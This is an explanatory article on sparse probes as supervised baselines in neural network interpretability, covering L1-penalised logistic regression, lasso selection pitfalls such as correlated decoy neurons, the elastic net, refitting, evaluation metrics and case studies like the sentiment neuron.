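# Sparse probes as supervised baselines for recovering concepts from neural network activations

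## Concepts, neurons and probes

A sparse probe is a classifier that uses a few of a neural network's neurons to predict whether an input has some property that people can label. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, use sparse probes to find which neurons respond to a property. They also use them as a baseline for methods that look for such properties without labels, especially the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that converts a model's internal values into a form that people may find easier to read. Because the probe is trained with labels, its score is a rough upper limit on how well the autoencoder can be expected to do without them.

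### From a sentence to a prediction

For supervised probing, a concept is a property of the input that people can recognise and label, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated several hundred thousand simple sentences from a grammar, each with labels for its tense and three other properties. "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is in the past tense, so its label is z = 1, while "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" gets z = 0. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units for which people have no description. A supervised probe cannot recover those undescribed units, because nobody can write labels for them.

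A language model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates the lists layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, a. In BERT base, for example, each layer outputs a vector with 768 entries for each token (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*). The tense label applies to the whole sentence, but the model produces a vector for every token. A probe can instead use the mean or maximum of each entry over the tokens, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes. This loses detail, since an average over a French passage cannot separate a response to French nouns from a response to French verbs.

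A probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors to predict the label. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each entry of the vector a weight, adds everything up with a constant b, and squeezes the sum s (the logit) into a probability p:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With three entries a = (2.0, 0.1, 0.7), weights w = (1.5, −0.4, 0) and b = −1, the logit is 1.96 and the probability p of past tense is about 0.88. Training chooses w and b to minimise the sum of −log p over the past-tense sentences and −log(1 − p) over the others. The language model stays frozen. A dense probe may put weight on every entry, while a k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights. The probe above is 2-sparse because its third weight is zero.

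### Neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers communicate through a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads the current sum h, computes something from it and adds the result. With normalisation left out, Barez and colleagues write one layer as

h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens. MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token separately. In the MLP, one matrix maps the stream to a vector that is typically much longer, a nonlinear function acts on each entry individually, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream.

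Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" in a strict sense, to mean one entry of this inner vector just after the nonlinear function. Sajjad and colleagues apply the word to a single output dimension of any component, and Mueller and colleagues use the label "Neuron" for a baseline that reads coordinates of the residual stream. The difference matters for a method that picks out single coordinates, because individual coordinates have a reason to carry meaning just after the nonlinear function but not in the residual stream.

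This is because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 90 degrees to (1, 3), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (3, −1) rather than (3, 0). The function treats the axes differently from every other direction, so the network's computation depends on which axis a piece of information lies along, and training can make use of this. Such a set of axes is called a privileged basis.

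No operation in the residual stream singles out the axes in this way. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every operation reads from the stream or writes to it through a matrix. One could rotate the whole stream, build the rotation into the matrices that write to it and the reverse rotation into those that read from it, and the model would compute the same function in different coordinates. If the coordinates are arbitrary, the representation of past tense should spread over all of them, with about 1/√d of its size in each, where d is the width of the stream. For the paper's model, which has a width of 1,280, this is under 3 per cent.

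Measurements only partly support the theory. In that model, which had 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values, above 6 in magnitude, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues ruled out several causes and suspected Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training one 12-million-parameter model with Adam and an identical one with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. The outliers appeared only under Adam. This is good evidence about the cause, though it comes from only one pair of small models trained on children's stories. But an unusually large coordinate does not necessarily track a concept such as past tense, so the outliers give little reason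 to expect ordinary concepts on single axes of the stream.

### Superposition

A privileged basis encourages a network to represent each concept with a single neuron, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts with the convenient case of an image classifier in which each neuron fires for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. This arrangement fails when the network has more features to represent than neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons.

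Three features can fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but they then interfere with each other. A reading along one direction also picks up −0.5 times the strength of each of the other two features. This is tolerable when few features are active at once, and a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere little with each other. Gurnee and colleagues note that in toy models, the most common and important features have their own dimensions, while the many rarer ones share dimensions.

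A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues (2020), who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Gurnee and colleagues found that small groups of neurons in the early layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, represent compound words such as "social security". Each of these neurons also fired on many unrelated strings.

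Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite a result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a sparse probe. In either case, the best single neuron for past tense may also fire for other things, and the probe may need more neurons to cancel those responses.

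### Looking for concepts without labels

Somebody has to name a concept and label examples of it before a probe can do anything, and Sajjad and colleagues count this as a major limitation of probing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only unlabelled activations, which is the attraction that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises. It has an encoder, which maps an activation vector x to a code f, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an approximation x̂ of the original:

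f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is called a latent. There are usually several times as many latents as entries in x, but training pushes the network to use only a few of them for any one input. The decoder therefore reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. This is an appropriate description if the model stores its features in superposition.

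A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents fᵢ. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder column at one, since the network could otherwise lower the second term by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without becoming sparser. Top-K autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input. An autoencoder is sparse in the sense that few latents are active on any given input, and which ones are active varies between inputs. "Sparse" means something different in "sparse probe", which refers to a probe that reads the same few neurons on every input.

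Researchers hope that a latent will be an interpretable feature, which *Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of sparse autoencoders, describes as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The training loss does not require this, so after training they use labels to score latents one at a time for a concept such as past tense. *SPARC* (2025) uses a typical procedure, which follows earlier work by Gao and colleagues. For each of 432 image labels, the experimenters shortlisted the 20 latents active on the most positive examples, then trained a logistic probe on each of those latents alone.

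If the best latent for past tense scores badly, we can't tell why from the score alone. The autoencoder may have failed, for instance by dividing tense among several latents. It may even have failed by chance, since the same autoencoder trained from different random seeds can recover very different concepts, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Or the activations at that layer may hold no usable trace of tense for any method to find.

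A probe trained with labels on the same activations helps to show whether a latent scores low because the autoencoder failed to capture the concept or because the activations don't contain it. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, linear probes predicted every concept almost perfectly, so a latent's low score indicated a failure of the autoencoder. A probe score used this way is called a supervised ceiling, or in some papers a "skyline", though it may not be a true upper bound. Those probes were dense, so they showed only that each concept could be read from the whole activation vector. A sparse probe uses only a few units, which makes it more comparable to a single latent.

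The two-stage procedure starts from labelled activation vectors, some of which the experimenter holds back for testing. The experimenter first trains a logistic probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. The experimenter then keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute weights and trains a new logistic probe on those alone, without the penalty. The baseline is the second probe's score on the held-back examples.

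### F1, AUROC and correlation

Studies report that score using several metrics, and the same probe can look perfect on one and mediocre on another. Suppose a probe sorts 100 test sentences, 20 of them in the past tense, by answering "past" whenever p exceeds 0.5.

| | Probe answers "past" | Probe answers "not past" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence is past | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) |
| Sentence is not past | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) |

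The probe is right 88 times out of 100, which sounds better than it is, because a probe that always answered "not past" would be right 80 times. Precision is the share of "past" answers that are correct, 16/24 or 0.67. Recall is the share of past-tense sentences that the probe catches, 16/20 or 0.80. F1 combines the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and comes to 0.73 here. It ignores the true negatives, so the large class of uninteresting sentences cannot inflate it. Gurnee and colleagues chose it as their main measure for much this reason, since they cared more about the positive class. One drawback is that its floor moves with the data. A probe that always answers "past" scores 0.33 on these sentences and would score 0.67 if half of them were in the past tense, so F1 values from datasets with different proportions are hard to compare.

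F1 also depends on the cut-off of 0.5, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher logit than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two past-tense sentences have logits 2.0 and 0.5 and three other sentences have 1.0, −1.0 and −2.0, the past-tense sentence has the higher logit in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

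AUROC saturates easily, and it cannot rank two methods that both score 1.0. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), logistic regression with 400 training examples and more than 2,000 coordinates reached an AUROC of exactly 1.0 on held-out data in 67 per cent of the test cases.

The Pearson correlation between a score and a label is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For a yes-or-no label it reduces to

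ρ = (m₁ − m₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without the concept, σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and q is the share of positives. Correlation needs no cut-off and works equally well on a probe's logit, a neuron or a latent. It is stricter than AUROC in one respect, because it also penalises spread within each class. Positives at 1 and 5 and negatives at −1 and −5 give a perfect AUROC, and a perfect F1 with the cut-off at zero, but a correlation of only 0.83.

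Mueller and colleagues find the unit that correlates best with each concept in a set, then average those correlations to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Gurnee and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between a classifier's yes-or-no answers and the labels. The Matthews coefficient for the table above is 0.66.

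## Choosing neurons with an L1 penalty

The first stage of the two-stage procedure picks k neurons out of hundreds or thousands. Trying every combination is impractical, since even 768 neurons contain about 2.2 trillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding the most predictive set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An L1 penalty avoids this search by penalizing the total absolute weight instead of the number of non-zero weights. The resulting problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima where an optimizer could get stuck. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use the penalty for the same reason in the reverse task, predicting one neuron's activation from a few concepts.

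### Why weights reach exactly zero

The experimenter chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

J(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The first part is the same logistic loss as before, averaged over the n training examples with labels z and predictions p. The penalty has strength λ and does not apply to the constant b.

The effect on a single weight depends on the quantity

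g_j = (1/n) Σ (z − p) a_j,

which is the average product of the probe's error and the activation of neuron j. Raising w_j by a small amount ε lowers the loss by about g_j ε. If w_j is currently zero, moving it by ε in either direction adds λε to the penalty, so the move is worthwhile only if g_j is larger than λ in absolute size. At the minimum, therefore:

- g_j = λ if w_j is positive
- g_j = −λ if w_j is negative
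- −λ ≤ g_j ≤ λ if w_j is zero.

This is called the subgradient condition because |w| has a corner at zero, where it has no single slope and any value from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. A neuron can therefore carry some information about the concept and still have a weight of exactly zero, if moving the weight away from zero would reduce the prediction loss by less than λ per unit of weight.

An L2 penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂² + …), has no such corner. Moving a weight from zero to ε adds λε² to the penalty, which is smaller than the gain of |g_j|ε when ε is small enough. Any neuron even slightly related to the remaining error therefore gets some weight, so weights are almost never exactly zero.

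The condition also determines which neuron gets the first nonzero weight. When λ is very large, every weight is zero and the probe gives every sentence the same probability q, the share of positive sentences. Then g_j is the covariance between neuron j and the label. For a neuron with a standard deviation of one, this equals their correlation multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), so as λ falls, the neuron with the highest absolute correlation enters first. If 20 per cent of the sentences are in the past tense and this neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, it enters at λ = 0.2.

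Logistic regression has no general formula for the weights, but least squares has one in a simple case. Suppose the columns of a data matrix X have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the aim is to minimise ½‖y − Xw‖² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Statisticians call least squares with an L1 penalty the lasso. If c_j is the coefficient that least squares would give without the penalty, then

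w_j = sign(c_j) × max(|c_j| − λ, 0).

This operation is soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, coefficients of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 become 2.5, 0.7 and 0. The third stays at zero because raising it by ε would reduce the loss by 0.4ε but increase the penalty by 0.5ε. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …) would instead divide all three coefficients by 1.5, giving 2.0, 0.8 and 0.27. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) gives the same formula with a threshold of λ/2, because its loss lacks the factor of ½. Soft thresholding also shrinks each nonzero coefficient by 0.5, and the refit in the second stage removes this distortion.

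Whether a program sets weights to exactly zero depends on how it handles the L1 penalty's corner at zero. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sparse logistic classifiers that separate human from machine-written text. After each training step, the program soft-thresholds the weights by the learning rate times λ. Adding the penalty to the loss and following its gradient instead leaves weights close to zero but not exactly zero. With Adam, sparsity levelled off regardless of λ, so the experimenters used stochastic gradient descent.

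### Scale and penalty strength

The size of a neuron's weight depends on the scale of its activations. Suppose neurons A and B carry separate and equally useful information about tense, but A's activations have a standard deviation of 10 and B's have one of 0.1. To shift the logit by 1 for each standard deviation, the probe must have a weight of 0.1 on A and 10 on B. The L1 penalty on B's weight is a hundred times larger, so that weight is likely to be set to zero. If the penalty is weak enough for both weights to stay nonzero, ranking the neurons by absolute weight instead puts B first merely because its activations are small.

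Standardising the activations removes both problems. The experimenter subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples. Each weight is then the change in the logit per standard deviation of that neuron's activation. Sajjad and colleagues recommend this step for neuron probing in general because the variance of neurons differs greatly between layers. It also matters within a layer of the residual stream, where a few coordinates can take extreme values.

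Sparse autoencoder latents need slightly different treatment. In the text-detection study, each latent's largest activation in a document ranged over several orders of magnitude. The experimenters divided each latent by its root-mean-square value but did not subtract the mean, so inactive latents stayed at zero. After training, they folded the scaling into the weights, which let the classifier run on raw activations.

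Researchers set λ in several ways. Zou and Hastie use tenfold cross-validation: they divide the training data into ten parts, fit on nine, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. This finds a λ that gives a probe with good predictions, but the probe may have far more than k non-zero weights. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a search that adjusts λ until the probe has close to the desired number of non-zero weights. Mueller and colleagues keep the k largest weights from one penalised probe. In their tests, this did better than mean-difference selection at low k, but mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10.

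A fixed setting is simpler but makes studies harder to compare. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses C = 1.0 to find neurons associated with repetitive and sycophantic text. In the usual software convention, C multiplies the loss summed over all examples, so C = 1.0 corresponds to λ = 1/n in the objective above. Doubling the dataset therefore halves the penalty relative to the average loss, and the same C may select a different number of neurons. The study also keeps only neurons with positive weights, which excludes any neuron whose low activation predicts the behaviour, even if it is an excellent predictor.

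It is hard to get very small sets with the L1 penalty alone. Oikarinen and Weng used a penalty that was 99 per cent L1 and found it difficult or unstable to get down to about five concepts per neuron. So they used the penalised weights only to shortlist candidates, then added them one at a time and refitted without a penalty.

### Near-duplicate neurons

Correlated neurons are a likely cause of such instability. If two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 0.6 on them, it can put 0.6 on either one or 0.3 on each. The predictions and the sum of absolute weights are the same in every case. Zou and Hastie prove that the lasso then has no unique solution, since any split of the total works equally well as long as the two weights don't have opposite signs.

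Real neurons are rarely identical, but near-duplicates can be worse for interpretation because the lasso's choice between them looks definite. For example, suppose two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.70 and 0.69 with a standardised target. With a loss of half the mean squared error and λ = 0.1, the lasso gives them weights of 0.6 and exactly 0. The second neuron gets no weight because its covariance with the error left by the first is 0.69 − 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.096, just below the penalty. A different sample of sentences could easily reverse the small difference between their correlations with the target, and the lasso would then choose the other neuron.

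Leaving out a duplicate barely reduces the probe's accuracy, and it is useful when the probe can use only k neurons. But the selected neurons could be mistaken for a complete list. A zero weight means only that a neuron adds too little to those already chosen, and the neuron may still carry information about tense.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared L1 selection, which chooses neurons jointly, with a rule that tested each neuron separately and kept those with a statistically significant difference and an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3. For text from four of the generators, including GPT-4 and Mistral, the L1 sets had 58 to 74 neurons and the individually tested sets had 238 to 784. The two methods chose largely different neurons. Redundancy can explain why L1 left out so many strong individual predictors, but not why it kept many neurons that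 must have failed the individual test. Such neurons can still help a joint probe, for instance by cancelling another neuron's response to something irrelevant.

### A decoy that enters first

A correlated neuron can also displace the neurons that an experimenter hopes to find. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent variables with a variance of one, and let y = x₁ + x₂. A decoy, x₃, also has a variance of one and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them:

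x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + e,

where e is independent noise with a variance of 0.28. The target does not contain x₃ at all, and x₁ and x₂ together predict it perfectly.

Yet x₃ is the best single predictor. The covariance of y with x₁ is 1, because x₁ contains nothing of x₂, and the same holds for x₂. The decoy contains part of both, so its covariance with y is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Dividing by the standard deviation of y, which is √2, gives correlations of 0.71 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.85 for x₃. As λ falls, the decoy enters at 1.2, before either of the variables that make up y. Solving the subgradient condition for half the mean squared error gives these weights:

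| λ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (decoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The decoy keeps a non-zero weight at every positive λ below 1.2. If the lasso used only x₁ and x₂, it would shrink both weights to 1 − λ and leave an error of λ(x₁ + x₂). The decoy's covariance with that error is 1.2λ, which exceeds the penalty of λ. The lasso therefore gives the decoy some weight to make up for part of the shrinkage in the other two.

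Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give the general rule, which they call the irrepresentable condition. Suppose that only some of the variables have non-zero coefficients in the true model. Regress each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, multiply each resulting coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient, and add up the products. The absolute value of the sum must be less than one for every irrelevant variable. In their notation,

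|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1,

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the relevant variables, C₂₁ holds those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and β₁ holds the true non-zero coefficients. Here the sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. If y were x₁ − x₂, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the decoy would cause no trouble.

Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right variables, with the right signs, as the data grow. The exception is a technical gap between sums strictly below one and sums that approach one in the limit. When the condition fails, collecting more examples does not solve the problem. Their demonstration uses 1,000 observations and a decoy whose coefficients on the two true variables are both 2/3. The lasso selects the decoy first and never drops it when the true coefficients are 2 and 3, but it finds the right pair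 when they are −2 and 3.

The condition always holds when there is one relevant variable and no other variable is perfectly correlated with it, so the lasso's guarantee applies if a single neuron accounts for a concept. With several relevant variables, the condition can fail. It holds if every pairwise correlation is below 1/(2q − 1) by some fixed margin, where q is the number of relevant variables, but for five relevant variables that bound is only 0.11. Zhao and Yu also drew random covariance matrices for 256 variables. With 32 relevant variables, 19.5 per cent of the matrices met the condition, and with 64 none did. A network's neurons do not have random covariances, so these percentages are only a reason for caution.

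The theory also assumes that a true set of variables exists. This is questionable for a probe, because people assign the tense label by reading the sentence, not by computing it from the neurons. If the aim is to predict tense from a single neuron, the decoy, x₃, is the right choice. Choosing it is a mistake if a researcher then treats it as a component of the concept, or if the probe can use two neurons and x₃ is one of them. Together, x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of only 0.88 with y, whereas x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 1.

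The method used to reduce the set to k neurons can change which ones are selected. In the example, no value of λ gives exactly two non-zero weights, because the lasso goes straight from one to three. Taking the two largest weights works at λ = 0.1 but selects the decoy at λ = 0.5. This suggests using a fairly weak penalty and then keeping only the k largest weights. Similarly, in Zhao and Yu's simulations, simple thresholding of unpenalised coefficients did as well as the lasso on large samples, although the lasso seemed to have an advantage on small ones.

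### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net for groups of correlated variables. It adds a squared penalty to the absolute one:

loss + λ₁(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) + λ₂(w₁² + w₂² + …).

The absolute term still has a corner at zero, so some weights are exactly zero. The squared term is smaller when weight is divided between similar neurons than when it is concentrated on one, since 0.3² + 0.3² is half of 0.6². Identical neurons must therefore receive identical weights. For near-duplicates with weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie show that the difference between the weights, relative to the size of y, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, which goes to zero as the correlation ρ between the two neurons approaches one.

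In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05 give weights of 0.33 and 0.24 instead of 0.6 and 0. A researcher would now see both neurons, and a small change in the sample would alter the weights only slightly.

The elastic net gains this stability by giving up some sparsity. In one of Zou and Hastie's simulations, 15 relevant variables formed three groups of five near-duplicates, and another 25 variables were noise. The lasso kept a median of 11 variables and the elastic net kept 16, close to the true number. The elastic net also cut the median prediction error by about a quarter. In their three other simulations, it kept one to three more variables than the lasso.

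Those extra variables are useful for studying which neurons relate to a concept, but they are a problem for a k-sparse probe. When k is 5, five near-copies of one neuron can fill every place and leave no room for other information. The elastic net also doesn't keep out the decoy. The squared penalty has zero slope at zero, so the first variable to enter is still the one with the largest covariance with the target.

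### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early result from an L1 probe came from a study that was not looking for individual neurons. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using sentiment labels. They then trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty to classify each review from the network's final state after reading it. The units were entries of the network's memory cell rather than neurons in the strict sense, but they too have a privileged basis, because the network's gates act on each entry separately.

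The experimenters used an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when labels were scarce. This is consistent with L1's known ability to learn from fewer examples when most of the inputs are irrelevant. The advantage led them to inspect the weights, where they found one unit that tracked sentiment across datasets. On IMDB film reviews, its values formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

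They then set a threshold on this unit alone, which amounts to selection followed by a refit with k = 1. The resulting classifier labelled 92.30 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, against 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. The comparison shows that one unit was nearly sufficient, but not that the other 4,095 lacked the information. Testing that would require a probe trained without the sentiment unit.

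Holding the sentiment neuron at 1 during generation produced positive reviews, and holding it at −1 produced negative ones, though some of these contained positive sentences. The neuron therefore affects the network's output as well as correlating with sentiment. It may still be an unusually favourable case, since the network was trained only on product reviews, and much of a review's wording depends on whether the customer is pleased.

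### Ranking neurons for grammar

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) turned inspecting probe weights into a general method. They studied recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, and labelled each word with its part of speech, morphology or semantic category. They then trained a logistic classifier to predict the labels from the activations for 20,000 sentences. They expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups, so they chose the elastic net to find both.

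They set the penalties by trying a grid of values on English parts of speech. Without a penalty, the classifier reached 94.01 per cent accuracy. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.00001, the setting they adopted, it reached 93.40. Raising λ₁ alone to 0.001 lowered accuracy to about 83 per cent, while the same increase in λ₂ left it at 93.09.

They then ranked the neurons for each label by absolute weight and counted how many of the top neurons it took to reach 25 per cent of the total weight. It took several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for sentence endings and only a couple for names of months. The words that most activated one neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". Another neuron had high positive values for present-tense verbs such as "supports" and high negative values for past-tense ones such as "misappropriated". A search for past-tense neurons that kept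 only positive weights would miss this one.

A high rank for grammar did not make a neuron especially important for translation. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without labels, by how closely each one matched some neuron in a separately trained copy of the network. Setting the top 50 of 2,000 neurons in this label-free ranking to zero lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Removing neurons in order of their importance for grammar lowered the score less, but more than removing those at the bottom of the label-free ranking.

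To check the grammar ranking, the experimenters kept only the top or bottom 10 per cent of neurons. In one test, they set all the other activations to zero and reused the original classifier. In another, they trained a new classifier on the remaining neurons. The table gives the percentage accuracy of part-of-speech tagging. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag.

| | English, translation | German, translation | German, language model |
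|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.6 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| All neurons | 93.5 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| Top 10%, original classifier | 69.8 | 65.9 | 39.7 |
| Bottom 10%, original classifier | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Top 10%, retrained | 89.1 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| Bottom 10%, retrained | 80.6 | 77.1 | 41.7 |

The top neurons beat the bottom ones in every comparison, so the ranking is informative. But the original classifier exaggerates the difference, because its weights were trained with all the neurons present. A new classifier trained on only the bottom 200 neurons of the English translation model still predicts the part of speech of four words in five. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because on English, a new classifier trained on the top 10 per cent of neurons scores below the baseline, which uses no neural network.

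## Refitting on k neurons and reading the result

As Dalvi and colleagues' retrained classifiers showed, weights that suit all the neurons together can be badly wrong for a few of them, so a sparse probe needs new weights once the experimenter has chosen its neurons. The full procedure is:

1. Split the labelled examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Standardise every neuron, using its mean and standard deviation on the training set.
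3. Train a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on all the neurons. The penalty must be weak enough to leave at least k non-zero weights.
4. Keep the k neurons with the largest absolute weights.
5. Train a new logistic probe on those k neurons alone, without the L1 penalty.
6. Score the new probe on held-out examples.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for other values of k, such as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10.

Steps 3 to 5 use only the training set. The experimenter chooses settings such as λ or the layer on the validation set and reports the score on the test set.

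### Undoing the shrinkage

The penalty that selects the neurons also distorts their weights. In the earlier example with perpendicular columns and λ = 0.5, the lasso turned least-squares coefficients of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 into 2.5, 0.7 and 0. The 0.5 reduction is 17 per cent of the first coefficient but 42 per cent of the second, so the second variable now counts for too little relative to the first. Fitting least squares again on the first two variables restores 3.0 and 1.2 and leaves the third at zero. This is called hard thresholding, because each coefficient either keeps its least-squares value or is set to zero.

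It is hard for one penalty both to select the right variables and to estimate their coefficients well. A large λ keeps out irrelevant variables but shrinks the useful ones heavily, while a small λ shrinks the useful ones less but lets more irrelevant ones in. Meinshausen (2007) points out that the lasso selects many noise variables when researchers choose λ by cross-validation. His relaxed lasso therefore has two settings. λ determines which variables stay, and φ, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how much of the penalty applies when refitting them. In the example, the two surviving coefficients become 3.0 − 0.5φ and 1.2 − 0.5φ. Setting φ = 1 gives the ordinary lasso, φ = 0.5 gives 2.75 and 0.95, and φ = 0 gives the refit with no penalty. A sparse probe's second stage corresponds to φ = 0, except that the experimenter first cuts the selected set down to k neurons.

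Refitting can make a large difference. *The Relaxed Lasso*, part of the documentation for the statistics package glmnet, fits the lasso with and without refitting to a small example dataset. Just after the first two variables enter, the lasso explains 5.5 per cent of the variance in the training data, while a refit on the same two variables explains 58.9 per cent. With the same two variables but a penalty about a third lower, the lasso explains 33.5 per cent. Cross-validation chose seven variables with refitting and nine without, at much the same error.

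The effect of refitting a probe depends on the metric. When k = 1, the logit is one neuron's activation multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. AUROC and correlation depend only on the sign of that weight, so refitting changes them only if the sign flips. But refitting can change F1 greatly. Suppose 20 per cent of the sentences are in the past tense, and a strong penalty leaves a weight of 0.3 on a standardised neuron, with a constant of −1.41. The probe then predicts "past" only when the activation is more than 4.7 standard deviations above its mean, which almost never happens, so F1 is close to zero however informative the neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues retrained their probes after selection. They also weighted the training examples so that both classes counted equally, which brings the constant much closer to zero.

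The theory of refitting is most complete for least squares. In *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) study a least squares refit on the variables the lasso selects. They prove that, as the data grow, the refit's prediction error falls at least as fast as the lasso's, and that the refit has less bias. They don't assume that a true set of variables exists, and instead target the best approximation that uses s variables, which suits a probe. The result holds even when the lasso misses some of the s variables, because the ones it misses have small coefficients. If the lasso finds all of them and selects few others, the refit can be strictly better than the lasso.

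Belloni and Chernozhukov also study versions that drop small lasso coefficients before refitting, as step 4 does. They warn that dropping too many can badly damage the fit when the target depends on many small coefficients, so they propose a rule that drops coefficients only while the refit stays close enough to the training data. They tested the methods on simulated data with 100 observations and 500 variables, five of which were relevant. With an intermediate signal, this rule and a plain refit clearly beat both the lasso and a refit with a conventional cut-off. With a strong signal, the two versions that dropped coefficients did best. A fixed k resembles a harsh cut-off if the concept depends on more than k neurons, which is one reason to repeat the procedure for several values of k.

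Refitting corrects the weights but not the choice of neurons. In the earlier decoy example with λ = 0.5, keeping two variables selects the decoy (weight 0.36) and one of the two variables that make up the target (weight 0.29). Refitting changes these weights to 0.94 and 0.44, so the decoy becomes even more prominent.

A logistic refit can also fail to converge. If the k neurons separate the training examples perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. According to the glmnet documentation, a logistic refit that is too strong can have convergence problems, and the package has an option that lowers the penalty toward zero in steps. A very small L2 penalty in step 5 also keeps the weights finite.

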